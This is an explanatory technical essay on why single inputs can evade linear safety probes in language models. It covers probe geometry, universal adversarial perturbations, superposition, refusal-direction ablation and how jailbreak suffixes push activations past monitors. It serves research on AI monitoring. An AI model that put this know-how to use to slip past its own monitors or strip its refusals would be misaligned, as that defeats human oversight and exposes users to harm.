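# What universal evasion inputs reveal about the geometry of safety-relevant features

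## Probes, layers and inputs that evade them

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a request. It flags the request when those numbers resemble the ones that harmful requests produce. Probes add little computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also found that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training data, especially when the inputs are very long.

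A universal evasion input is one fixed addition to the input that makes a probe classify most harmful requests as harmless. It is a practical problem for anyone who relies on the probe, but it is also evidence about the model. Requests about weapons, fraud and malware have little in common as text. If one addition makes the probe miss all of them, it acts either on something their internal representations share or on a weakness of the probe that has little to do with harm. To tell which, we need to know the geometry of harmfulness and refusal in the model's internal states.

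### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. For one token, its value after layer L is

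x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L

where x_0 is the embedding and f_k is what layer k added. Each f_k depends on the sum up to that point, so a change near the start can alter every later term. What one layer writes also stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Layers also use attention to move information between tokens, always from the stream of an earlier token to that of a later one. The last token of a request is therefore the first whose stream can contain information from the whole request, and many probes read there.

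An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies four models whose activations each contain between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. If we treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, we can describe the distance between two requests, or the direction from one group of requests to another.

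### How a linear probe scores a request

To build a linear probe, a developer runs requests labeled harmful or harmless through the model and records the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, then finds a vector of weights w, one for each coordinate, and an offset b. The probe's score for an activation x is w·x + b, the weighted sum of x's coordinates plus the offset. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the request. Tsatsos fitted such probes on a few hundred prompts, after averaging each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens.

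For a simple example, suppose a model's activations held only two numbers, the fitted weights were w = (3, 4) with b = −25, and the threshold were 0. The table lists eight invented requests, and its last column shows how a shift, explained below, affects the harmful ones.

| Request | Activation | Score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | (1, 2) | −14 | – |
| Harmless B | (2, 1) | −15 | – |
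| Harmless C | (2, 3) | −7 | – |
| Harmless D | (3, 2) | −8 | – |
| Harmful E | (2, 4) | −3 | −9 |
| Harmful F | (4, 4) | 3 | −3 |
| Harmful G | (6, 3) | 5 | −1 |
| Harmful H | (4, 6) | 11 | 5 |

The probe flags F, G and H but misses E. The points where the score is 0 form a line, the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to w. A request's margin is its distance from that boundary, which equals the absolute value of its score divided by the length of w, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. H lies 2.2 units inside the flagged region, and E lies 0.6 units outside it. Only movement along w changes the score. For example, moving a request by (4, −3) shifts it five units but leaves its score unchanged, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.

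Two more numbers measure how well the probe separates the two groups overall. Separation, written d', is the difference between the mean scores of the two classes divided by their pooled standard deviation. The harmful requests average 4, the harmless ones average −11, and the pooled standard deviation is 5, so d' is 3. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table has sixteen such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in all of them, because even E scores above C. AUROC is 1, although the probe misses a quarter of the harmful requests because its threshold is too high.

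If all four harmful activations shift by 1.2 units in the direction opposite to w, each harmful score drops by 1.2 × 5 = 6, and the probe catches only H. Separation falls from 3 to 1.8. The harmful request still scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen pairs, an AUROC of 0.875, and lowering the threshold to −6 would again catch three of the four without a false alarm. When the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d'/√2), where d' is the separation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula gives 0.98 before the shift and 0.90 after it, close to the values counted from the eight points.

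Real probes behave this way too. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and kept the intent fixed. At a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts, a linear probe flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 43% of the indirect ones, while its AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.91. Tsatsos found a larger drop between two test sets, where thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one set caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other. Ranking was also worse on the second set, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on the first. An input can therefore evade a probe at a fixed threshold whether the harmful activations have shifted slightly or mixed completely with the harmless ones, which are very different geometries.

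The example also shows that the linearity of a probe explains only part of universal evasion. Shifting an activation x by v changes the probe's score by w·v, since w·(x + v) + b = (w·x + b) + w·v. This change is the same for every request, so a large enough shift in a direction that lowers the score (a benign direction) defeats any linear probe. But an evasion input is added to the model's input, and the layers between the input and the probe are not linear, so the same addition could shift the activations of different requests in different directions. We still need to explain why the model shifts most of them the same way along w.

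### Three senses of "universal"

An addition is universal across requests when it works on many harmful requests, including ones that weren't used to make it. This is what *universal* usually means, and an addition can be more or less universal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines when a suffix made for one prompt also works on another. One of the features it tests is how far the suffix pushes activations against the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones.

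An input is universal across layers if it lowers the scores of separate probes at several depths of the same model. The residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers wrote, so successes at neighbouring layers are not independent evidence. An input that evades probes at ten layers may have caused a single disturbance that persists through all ten.

An evasion input made for one model might also work on another. Unrelated models' activations may differ even in their number of dimensions, so a direction in one model has no obvious counterpart in the other. Models trained from a common base are easier to compare. Tsatsos fitted probes on a base model and applied them, unchanged, to models produced from it by further training. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.03. Related models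 evidently share much of the geometry that a probe uses, which gives some reason to expect shared weaknesses too, though Tsatsos did not test evasion inputs.

### Evading a probe and making the model comply

A probe can flag a reworded request that the model answers, or miss one that it refuses. Karne sampled eight replies to each request from Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Of the 647 indirect versions, the model answered 340 and refused 307. The linear probe flagged 67% of the refused requests and 21% of the answered ones. It therefore missed about 100 requests that the model refused and caught about 70 that the model answered. The two failures are still correlated, since the probe missed most of the answered requests but only about a third of the refused ones.

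The gap can be wider under deliberate attack. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, collected jailbreaks, which are requests rewritten or padded to make a model comply, and kept only those that had succeeded. A logistic-regression probe applied at the end of the request, with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, still detected harm in 84% of them on average across jailbreak types.

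Part of the explanation is where a probe reads the activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a harm score as a mixture of the model's judgement of the request and its plan to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary data because models refuse most harmful requests, so the study used prompts that some models refuse and others answer. If a score carries the plan, it should be high for the models that refuse a given prompt and low for those that answer it. Across fifteen models and thirty-eight ways of reading the activations, scores taken at the last token of the user's instruction were largely independent of each model's own decision, while scores taken at the last token before the reply followed it. Evading a probe at the later position may therefore show little more than that the model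 has stopped planning to refuse. Evasion at the earlier position bears more directly on how the model represents the request.

### The finding and its reach across layers

Bailey and colleagues found one optimised continuous input, made of numbers that don't correspond to words, that hid unseen harmful requests from probes. Their search for a universal input made of ordinary tokens failed. A continuous input can take values that no text produces, so its success shows that the model can be in states where it handles a harmful request and the probe does not flag it. Neither this result nor the failed search establishes whether a single piece of text could put the model in such states for most requests.

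There is less evidence that one input fools probes at many layers than that it fools them on many requests. Most of the monitors in the study scored several layers separately and then averaged the scores. An average can fall because every layer's score fell, or because a few fell a lot: layers scoring 2, 2, 2 and −10 average −1, which is below a threshold of 0, although three of the four scores are still above it. Bailey and colleagues show layer-by-layer scores for one harmful response, with the monitor bypassed throughout, but they don't break down the universal input's success by layer over a whole test set. Their clearest test across layers used an image classifier with 52 probes, and they fooled most of the probes at once. However, they computed a separate change for each image, so this test doesn't show that a single change works on many images.

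*HARC* (2026), a study of harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama and Qwen models, offers some support. It tested prompts from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, and found that they pushed the harm reading below zero at nearly all layers in both. But each request had its own prompt. The evidence supports the claim that one input can defeat a monitor that pools many layers. It is plausible that the same input would also defeat a separate probe at every layer, but this has not been measured directly.

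### Four readings and two disputes

The simplest explanation for universal evasion is that harmful and harmless requests differ mainly along one direction, so a single shift toward the harmless side hides every kind of harm. If refusal instead depends on several independent directions, a shift along one should leave the others intact, and a universal input has to do something more complicated. The probe may also have learned surface cues such as blunt wording instead of harm, in which case evasion reveals more about the probe's training data than about the model. Or the model may still represent harm where the probe misses it, at another token or in a direction the probe ignores.

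Researchers also disagree about two factual questions that affect all of these readings. The first is whether probes at different layers fail together because the residual stream carries one disturbance forward or because the probes learned the same mistake. The second is how far apart harmful and harmless representations are to begin with. A small gap is easy to cross, but in thousands of dimensions, whether the gap is small can depend on how distance is measured.

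## What universal perturbations show about decision boundaries

The geometric argument about universal evasion comes from research on image classifiers. By 2016 researchers knew that a tiny change computed for one photograph could make a neural network mislabel it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that the same tiny change could make a network mislabel most photographs, and they attributed this to the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Later work has revised their explanation, and part of it doesn't apply to safety probes.

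### One vector that fools most images

Suppose a classifier gives the label k(x) to an image x, which is a list of pixel values. A vector v is a universal perturbation if it satisfies two constraints:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first constraint caps the size of v at ξ. Without this cap the definition would be trivial, because a large enough v would obscure the content of any image. The second requires that adding v change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the largest share of images on which v may fail. Any change counts, even if the original label was wrong.

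Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They allowed v to change each pixel value by at most 10, where the largest value in a typical image is about 250. On 50,000 images not used to compute v, one vector changed 93.3% of CaffeNet's labels, and another changed 93.7% of VGG-F's. The rate was 84.0% on ResNet-152, the deepest of the six, and 78% to 79% on the other three.

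These vectors can be computed from little data. The main experiments used 10,000 images, but a vector computed from 500, fewer than one per category, still fooled the network GoogLeNet on over 30% of unseen images. A vector computed for any one of the six networks also fooled each of the others on 39% to 74% of images.

More than one direction can fool the same network. When the researchers repeated the computation for GoogLeNet with the images in a different order, they got a different vector each time. The normalised inner product of any two of these vectors was at most 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Retraining gave limited protection, as one would expect if many directions work. After VGG-F was retrained on images altered by ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it 76.2% of the time. After a second round of retraining,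 the rate was 80.0%.

### What the boundaries near different images share

To find out why the universal perturbation v works, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with other vectors of the same length on CaffeNet. Each vector had a Euclidean norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. The universal perturbation fooled the network on about 85% of images, and a random vector did so on 10%.

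Random vectors are weak because the space has many dimensions. In d dimensions, a random vector of length L typically extends about L/√d along any given direction. To cross a boundary at distance r, it must be about r√d long, or roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images. If the boundaries near different images faced unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need a similar length. The universal perturbation actually found was ten times shorter, so the boundaries must have something in common.

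They looked for it in the normals to the decision boundary. For each image x, let r(x) be the shortest vector from x to the boundary. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it, so it gives the direction the boundary faces near x. The matrix N has these vectors, each scaled to length 1, as its columns.

The singular values of N measure how its columns spread over a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction they share most. A hundred identical unit columns would give one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine zeros, while a hundred perpendicular unit columns would give a hundred singular values of 1. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, so all the normals are parallel and only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values decayed quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors decayed slowly. Most normals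 near natural images therefore lie largely within a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

If that subspace matters, even a random vector inside it should do well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew one of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, and it fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, well above 10% and well below 85%. If boundaries are flat, adding a random vector v moves about half the images toward their nearest boundary and the other half away. Unless v reaches some other class's boundary, it can't fool the network on much more than half the images, however well the subspace fits.

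### What flat boundaries can explain

Much the same group proved a theorem about this a year later. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, assumed that the boundary near each image is flat, that every image lies at distance 1 from its boundary and that all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v, of length at most

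√(e·m) / δ

with e ≈ 2.718, that fools at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here an image counts as fooled if either adding or subtracting v changes its label. If only a share s of each normal's length lies in the subspace, the bound grows by a factor of 1/s.

The proof picks v at random within the subspace. The component of v along any one normal is typically the length of v divided by √m, so a length of order √m is enough to reach most boundaries. The factor √e/δ allows for draws where that component is unusually small. On average, random vectors of this length fool the classifier on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, so at least one vector must fool it on at least that fraction.

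For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 16.5 when m = 1 and about 165 when m = 100. Both figures are larger than necessary. When m = 1, the normals are all parallel, and a shift of length 1 along them reaches every boundary. When m = 100, suppose the normals point equally often along 100 perpendicular directions. To fool 90% of images, v needs a component of 1 along 90 of those directions, which gives it a length of √90, or about 9.5. The required length still grows with √m, because a universal perturbation has to be longer when the boundaries face more independent directions.

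Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model could not fully explain their earlier results. In a linear classifier with L classes, the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions. In deep networks they typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound very large. With m = 1,000 dimensions, for instance, it is about 521 times the distance to the boundary. An ImageNet network of that period took in roughly 150,000 numbers per image, so random noise needs a length of only about √150,000, or 390, times that distance. The bound is then larger than the length random noise needs, yet the real perturbations were ten times shorter than random noise.

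### Shared curvature

Their second theorem relies on curvature and makes no assumption about the normals. A boundary is positively curved near an image if it bends around the image, as a circle bends around a point inside it. A point one unit inside a circle of radius 4 can reach the edge by moving parallel to the tangent at the nearest point on the circle, after √7, or about 2.6, units. If the boundary were flat, the same movement would never reach it.

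Suppose that, near almost every image, the boundary has curvature of at least κ along most directions in some shared subspace of m dimensions. (The circle has κ = 1/4.) Then there is a universal perturbation of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

again with every image at distance 1 from its boundary. It fools a share 1 − δ of images, minus the share of directions in which the curvature condition fails. For δ = 0.1, m = 100 and κ = 1/4 the bound is about 3.0, compared with 165 under the flat model. A larger subspace now shortens the perturbation, and adding v is enough, without the option of subtracting it.

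The experiment used LeNet, a small network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. From 100 training images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the directions along which the boundary curved most on average. They drew random vectors from the span of those directions, each a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool the network. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, more than vectors drawn from the span of the boundary's normals did. If the boundaries were flat, a random vector would point away from the boundary about half the time, so the high rate would be hard to explain. If the boundary bends around the image, moving either way along a curved direction crosses it.

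Curvature also explains why universal perturbations vary so much. Two random vectors in a 100-dimensional subspace typically have a normalised inner product of about 1/√100, or 0.1, so many nearly perpendicular vectors can work. Retraining against some of them leaves the rest of the subspace available for new perturbations.

More recent measurements support only part of this. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, developed a method that corrects errors in earlier estimates of curvature and applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each image they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. A change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions reduced an ordinary network's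 accuracy to zero. The boundary is therefore close to an image in many directions at once, so different perturbations can succeed. However, they found these directions separately for each image and did not test whether different images share them.

Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image more than around it. The boundaries therefore don't wrap around images on every side. This is compatible with the 2017 theorem, which needs positive curvature only in a subspace that many images share. An average over all directions could easily hide such a subspace. They also confirmed that more strongly curved boundaries are associated with greater vulnerability. Adversarial training, in which a network learns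 from attacked examples, flattened the boundaries and moved them further from the images.

In an earlier study, *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Gupta, Sinha and colleagues examined the boundary between each pair of classes in a network that reads handwritten digits. They collected points on each boundary near many different images and fitted one flat surface to them. The fit was good for 38 of 81 boundaries in an ordinary network and for none in an adversarially trained one. This result and the last finding seem to conflict, but they can both be true because Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at individual points. A boundary can be almost flat near each image and still face different ways near different images.

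Gupta and colleagues repeated the singular-value analysis and found that adversarial training made it harder for one vector to fool many images. In the ordinary network, the singular values of the image-specific perturbations decayed quickly, and a random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled 36% of images. In the adversarially trained network, the singular values decayed more slowly, and such a vector fooled 1.7% of images. A flat decision boundary makes a classifier vulnerable to a universal perturbation only if its flat pieces face similar directions.

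### Why evading one linear probe is uninformative

In the image experiments, v is added to the input of a whole network. The network's design doesn't force the boundary normals to line up, so their alignment was an empirical finding. A linear probe on a model's activations, by contrast, has a flat boundary by construction. Its normal is w everywhere, so the matrix N has a single nonzero singular value and m = 1.

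A large enough shift along −w hides every harmful request from the probe. In the previous section's example, any shift longer than 2.2 units is enough. The same sign works for every flagged request because they all lie on the same side of the boundary.

None of this depends on what the probe detects. It would hold equally for a probe that picks out requests containing the letter q, or for one fitted to labels chosen by coin toss. Universal evasion of a single linear probe in activation space therefore says nothing about how the model represents harm. (Nor, on its own, does a shift that evades several probes at one layer, since one always exists if their weight vectors are linearly independent.)

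Comparing the shift with random vectors doesn't help here, although it was very informative for image classifiers. In the activation spaces of the models Tsatsos studied, a random shift must be about 60 to 72 times longer than a shift along −w to change the score by a similar amount. That ratio depends only on the number of dimensions, so it is the same for every linear probe on a given activation space.

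The size of the shift can be informative when compared with distances between real activations. If a shift much smaller than the ordinary variation among harmful requests hides most of them, the probe's boundary runs close to the activations it is supposed to flag. If the shift must be several times the class gap to hide them, the shifted activations may be unlike any the model computes on ordinary text.

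### Whether an input can produce the shift

An attacker who controls only the input can't shift activations arbitrarily. In *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, a mathematical study of how safety scores drift between translations of the same request, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) note that a ball around an activation may contain directions that no prompt produces. A guarantee that covers the whole ball may therefore be stricter than necessary, and a shift that evades a probe in theory may be impossible to produce with a real prompt.

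Some algebra shows what would have to be true of the model for one input change to work on many requests. Suppose we change the embeddings of request i by a small vector u. To a first approximation, the layers below the probe turn this into an activation shift J_i u, where J_i is a matrix that depends on the request. The probe's score then changes by

w·(J_i u) = (J_iᵀ w)·u

The vector J_iᵀ w gives the direction of input change that most affects the score of request i. It plays the same role as a boundary normal in the image experiments, with the model and the probe together acting as the classifier. The probe's w is the same for every request, but J_i varies, so these vectors may point in quite different directions.

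The singular-value analysis is informative again here because it shows whether the vectors J_iᵀ w for many harmful requests lie mostly in a few dimensions. If they do, a single small u may lower most of the scores. This concentration would be a fact about the model, since the probe's linearity doesn't guarantee it. If the vectors are spread over many dimensions, a universal input has to be much larger or exploit curvature in the layers below the probe.

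The continuous input that Bailey and colleagues found worked on unseen requests, which suggests some shared structure. But it is weak evidence about small changes, because it could lie far from the original embeddings, where the approximation above no longer holds. The approximation also ignores that ordinary text allows only a limited set of values for u.

Evading a probe also differs from fooling an image classifier because a harmful request must cross to the harmless side, while an image counted as fooled if it received any of 999 other labels. Most images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected occupy large regions of image space. High fooling rates on images therefore don't imply that universal evasion of a probe is equally easy.

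### Features that share dimensions

Work since 2025 suggests why the same addition might lower the harm scores of unrelated requests. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of its input such as being in French, as a direction in activation space. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others.

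If feature i has the unit direction v_i and is active with strength a_i, the reading of feature j from an activation x is

v_j·x = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i·v_j)

where the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once and the sum stays small, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose that 100 features unrelated to harm each have an inner product of −0.1 with the harm direction, and that an added piece of input activates each with strength 0.1. Each lowers the harm reading by only 0.01. Together they lower it by 1, enough to cancel a harm feature that is active with strength 1.

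This would explain why the same addition works across requests. The inner products between feature directions don't depend on the request, so the addition lowers every harm reading by the same amount as long as it activates the same features each time. Evasion could then work entirely through features unrelated to harm, and the model might still represent the harm feature at full strength.

The clearest evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from small artificial networks. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) report that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in the first such models, from 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended those experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition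 by making features rarer, because rare features seldom occur together and can share dimensions with little harm to the reconstruction. Vulnerability rose almost in step with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one kind of attack.

The effect ran in both directions, as training the networks on attacked examples also reduced the number of features per dimension. The one exception to the general trend was a dip in vulnerability when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

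No one can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image network, trained against attacks of different strengths. They applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct activations from a limited number of learned features, to each version. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because activations could become easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

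They also found that a strong, multi-step attack on ResNet18 activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as a clean image did. That fits the idea of many small contributions. A weaker, single-step attack barely changed the number of active features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the direction of individual attacks. They began with a linear network in which an encoder W squeezes the input into m dimensions and a vector w_c then reads out the score for each class c. The small input change that best turns class j into class k is proportional to

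Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This is the boundary normal mapped back to input space, as J_iᵀ w was for the probe. The formula doesn't contain the input, so in a linear network the same vector works for every example of class j.

Attacks found by numerical search matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the class directions perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

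The same experiments suggest why perturbations transfer between networks. When the features in the training data were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations led the networks to arrange the features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, image networks built from the same kind of layers as language models. They narrowed the last layer before the class scores to m dimensions. An attack that changes the model's prediction from truck to car also changes the scores of unrelated classes such as horse and ship, and they tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict these side effects. The table gives their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

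| Dimensions (m) | Mean overlap between class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

Overlap predicts the side effects well in a narrow layer and poorly in a wide one. The narrowest layers also made the network much less accurate, but the overlaps followed the same trend in another type of network whose accuracy fell less. The effect also appears without an artificially narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, reduced the effective dimensions of the network's activations from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

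Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their evidence from realistic networks concerns the final layer, where the class directions are known. Arora et al. point out that the vision-transformer results are correlations with overlap in that layer and don't involve features recovered from inside the network. Safety probes usually read intermediate layers, where researchers must first find the features. The attacks were also specific to each image, so these experiments didn't test the inference from superposition to universal evasion outside the linear case.

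Harm may also not be a typical feature. Ahnouch and Elaachak trained 24 small networks that each compress 80 features into 20 dimensions. When the training objective weighted all features equally, the amount of superposition explained 82% of the variation in damage from attacks. When they added networks with unequal weights, it explained only 11%. The most important feature's direction overlapped less with the others, and it received about a quarter of the interference that a median feature did. If safety training makes harm an important feature, unrelated features may disturb it less than the overall amount of superposition would suggest.

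The paper's one test on a real model used a multilingual sentence encoder with 384 dimensions. It compared the direction of a score, which measured similarity to a harmless English query, with the ways activations change when a sentence is translated. About 98% of the score direction's length lay within the span of those changes, so translation alone could move the score. But the span had 221 dimensions, so a random direction would already have about 76% of its length inside it. The test didn't involve a harm direction or a language model that answers requests, so how much a harm direction overlaps with unrelated features in such a model is still an open question.

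## The view that harmful and harmless requests differ along one direction

The simplest of the four readings is that a universal evasion input only has to shift activations along the one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Most of the evidence for this reading is about whether models refuse, and it is only indirect evidence about probes. However, some of the experiments edit activations directly, so they test for a causal effect.

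### The refusal direction

At a given layer and token, the refusal direction is

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

where μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In the first section's example of eight requests, the means are (4, 4.25) and (2, 2), so r = (2, 2.25). Its length, about 3.0, is the class gap. It points almost the same way as the probe's weights (3, 4), although the two can differ much more in a real model.

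Any two groups with different means have a difference-in-means direction, so the existence of r is not evidence for the view. Good separation along r is not evidence for it either. Suppose harmless requests lie at the origin, and each of ten equally common kinds of harm moves an activation 10 units along its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Then r has length √10, or about 3.2. Every harmful request has a component of about 3.2 along r and every harmless one has a component of 0, so a probe along r separates them perfectly, even though harm occupies ten directions. But removing the component along r from a harmful activation leaves 90% of its squared length. To distinguish this case from one where harm occupies a single direction, we need to remove r and see what the model does.

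Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They computed r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. From these candidates, they chose the one whose removal best suppressed refusal on a separate validation set. It also had to induce refusal when added, and its removal had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

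ablation: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

addition: x′ = x + r

They applied ablation at every layer and token, and addition at every token of the layer that r came from.

### What ablation and addition did

Ablation reduced refusals in all 13 models on 100 new harmful requests in ten categories. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

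Ablation had few side effects. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, where every model's score fell, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, perhaps because it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

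These results rule out ten separate directions, because removing r would then leave most of the harm in place, but refusal could still depend on several components. If a model refuses only when two components are both present, removing either one stops it from refusing, so each would pass the ablation test as if it were the only one. Adding r wouldn't reveal this, because a difference of means can contain both components.

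It is also unclear whether r represents harm or the decision to refuse. When Arditi and colleagues gave the ablated Llama-2 7B its standard system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, it produced harmful replies to 23% of requests, compared with 80% without the prompt. To follow that instruction, the model must still have had some way to tell which content was harmful. But they also found that base models, which have had no safety training and do not refuse, have higher components along the chat model's r on harmful requests than on harmless ones. So r seems to carry some information about harm before a model learns to refuse, but not all the information the chat model can use.

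Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for other models. It does not hold for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating the direction computed at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests. Ablating a direction computed at the last token of the model's reasoning reversed none. Ablating a third, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

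A direction that controls refusal may not be the only one that does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including cases where a request is underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which many directions act through one shared control. Ablation in the same study left several refusal components in place, so the shared control is only part of the mechanism.

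### How suffixes move activations

An evasion input has to change a model's activations without editing them directly. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix that made Qwen 1.8B answer a wide range of harmful requests. On 128 such requests, the suffix reduced the activations' cosine similarity with r to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length had little effect.

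They traced the change to individual attention heads. The eight heads that contributed most to r normally attend to the request, but with the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead. This would help explain why one suffix works on many requests, since the content of the request matters less when these heads attend to it less. The result is limited in what it shows about harm, because the suffix comes after the request and so cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens.

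*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tested whether the pattern holds beyond one suffix. The study first appeared in October 2025 and has since been revised. It produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. It used three measurements, all taken at the end-of-instruction token:

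- Refusal connectivity is a_i·r, where a_i is the activation for request i without a suffix.
- Suffix push is a_i·r − a_ij·r, where a_ij is the activation for request i with suffix j. It is positive when the suffix moves the activation against r.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a_ij − a_i that is perpendicular to r.

A logistic regression then predicted whether each suffix worked on each request. Its predictors were the three measurements and their pairwise products, and each request and each suffix had its own baseline success rate. The table gives the main coefficients, with each measurement scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

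| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal R² | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |

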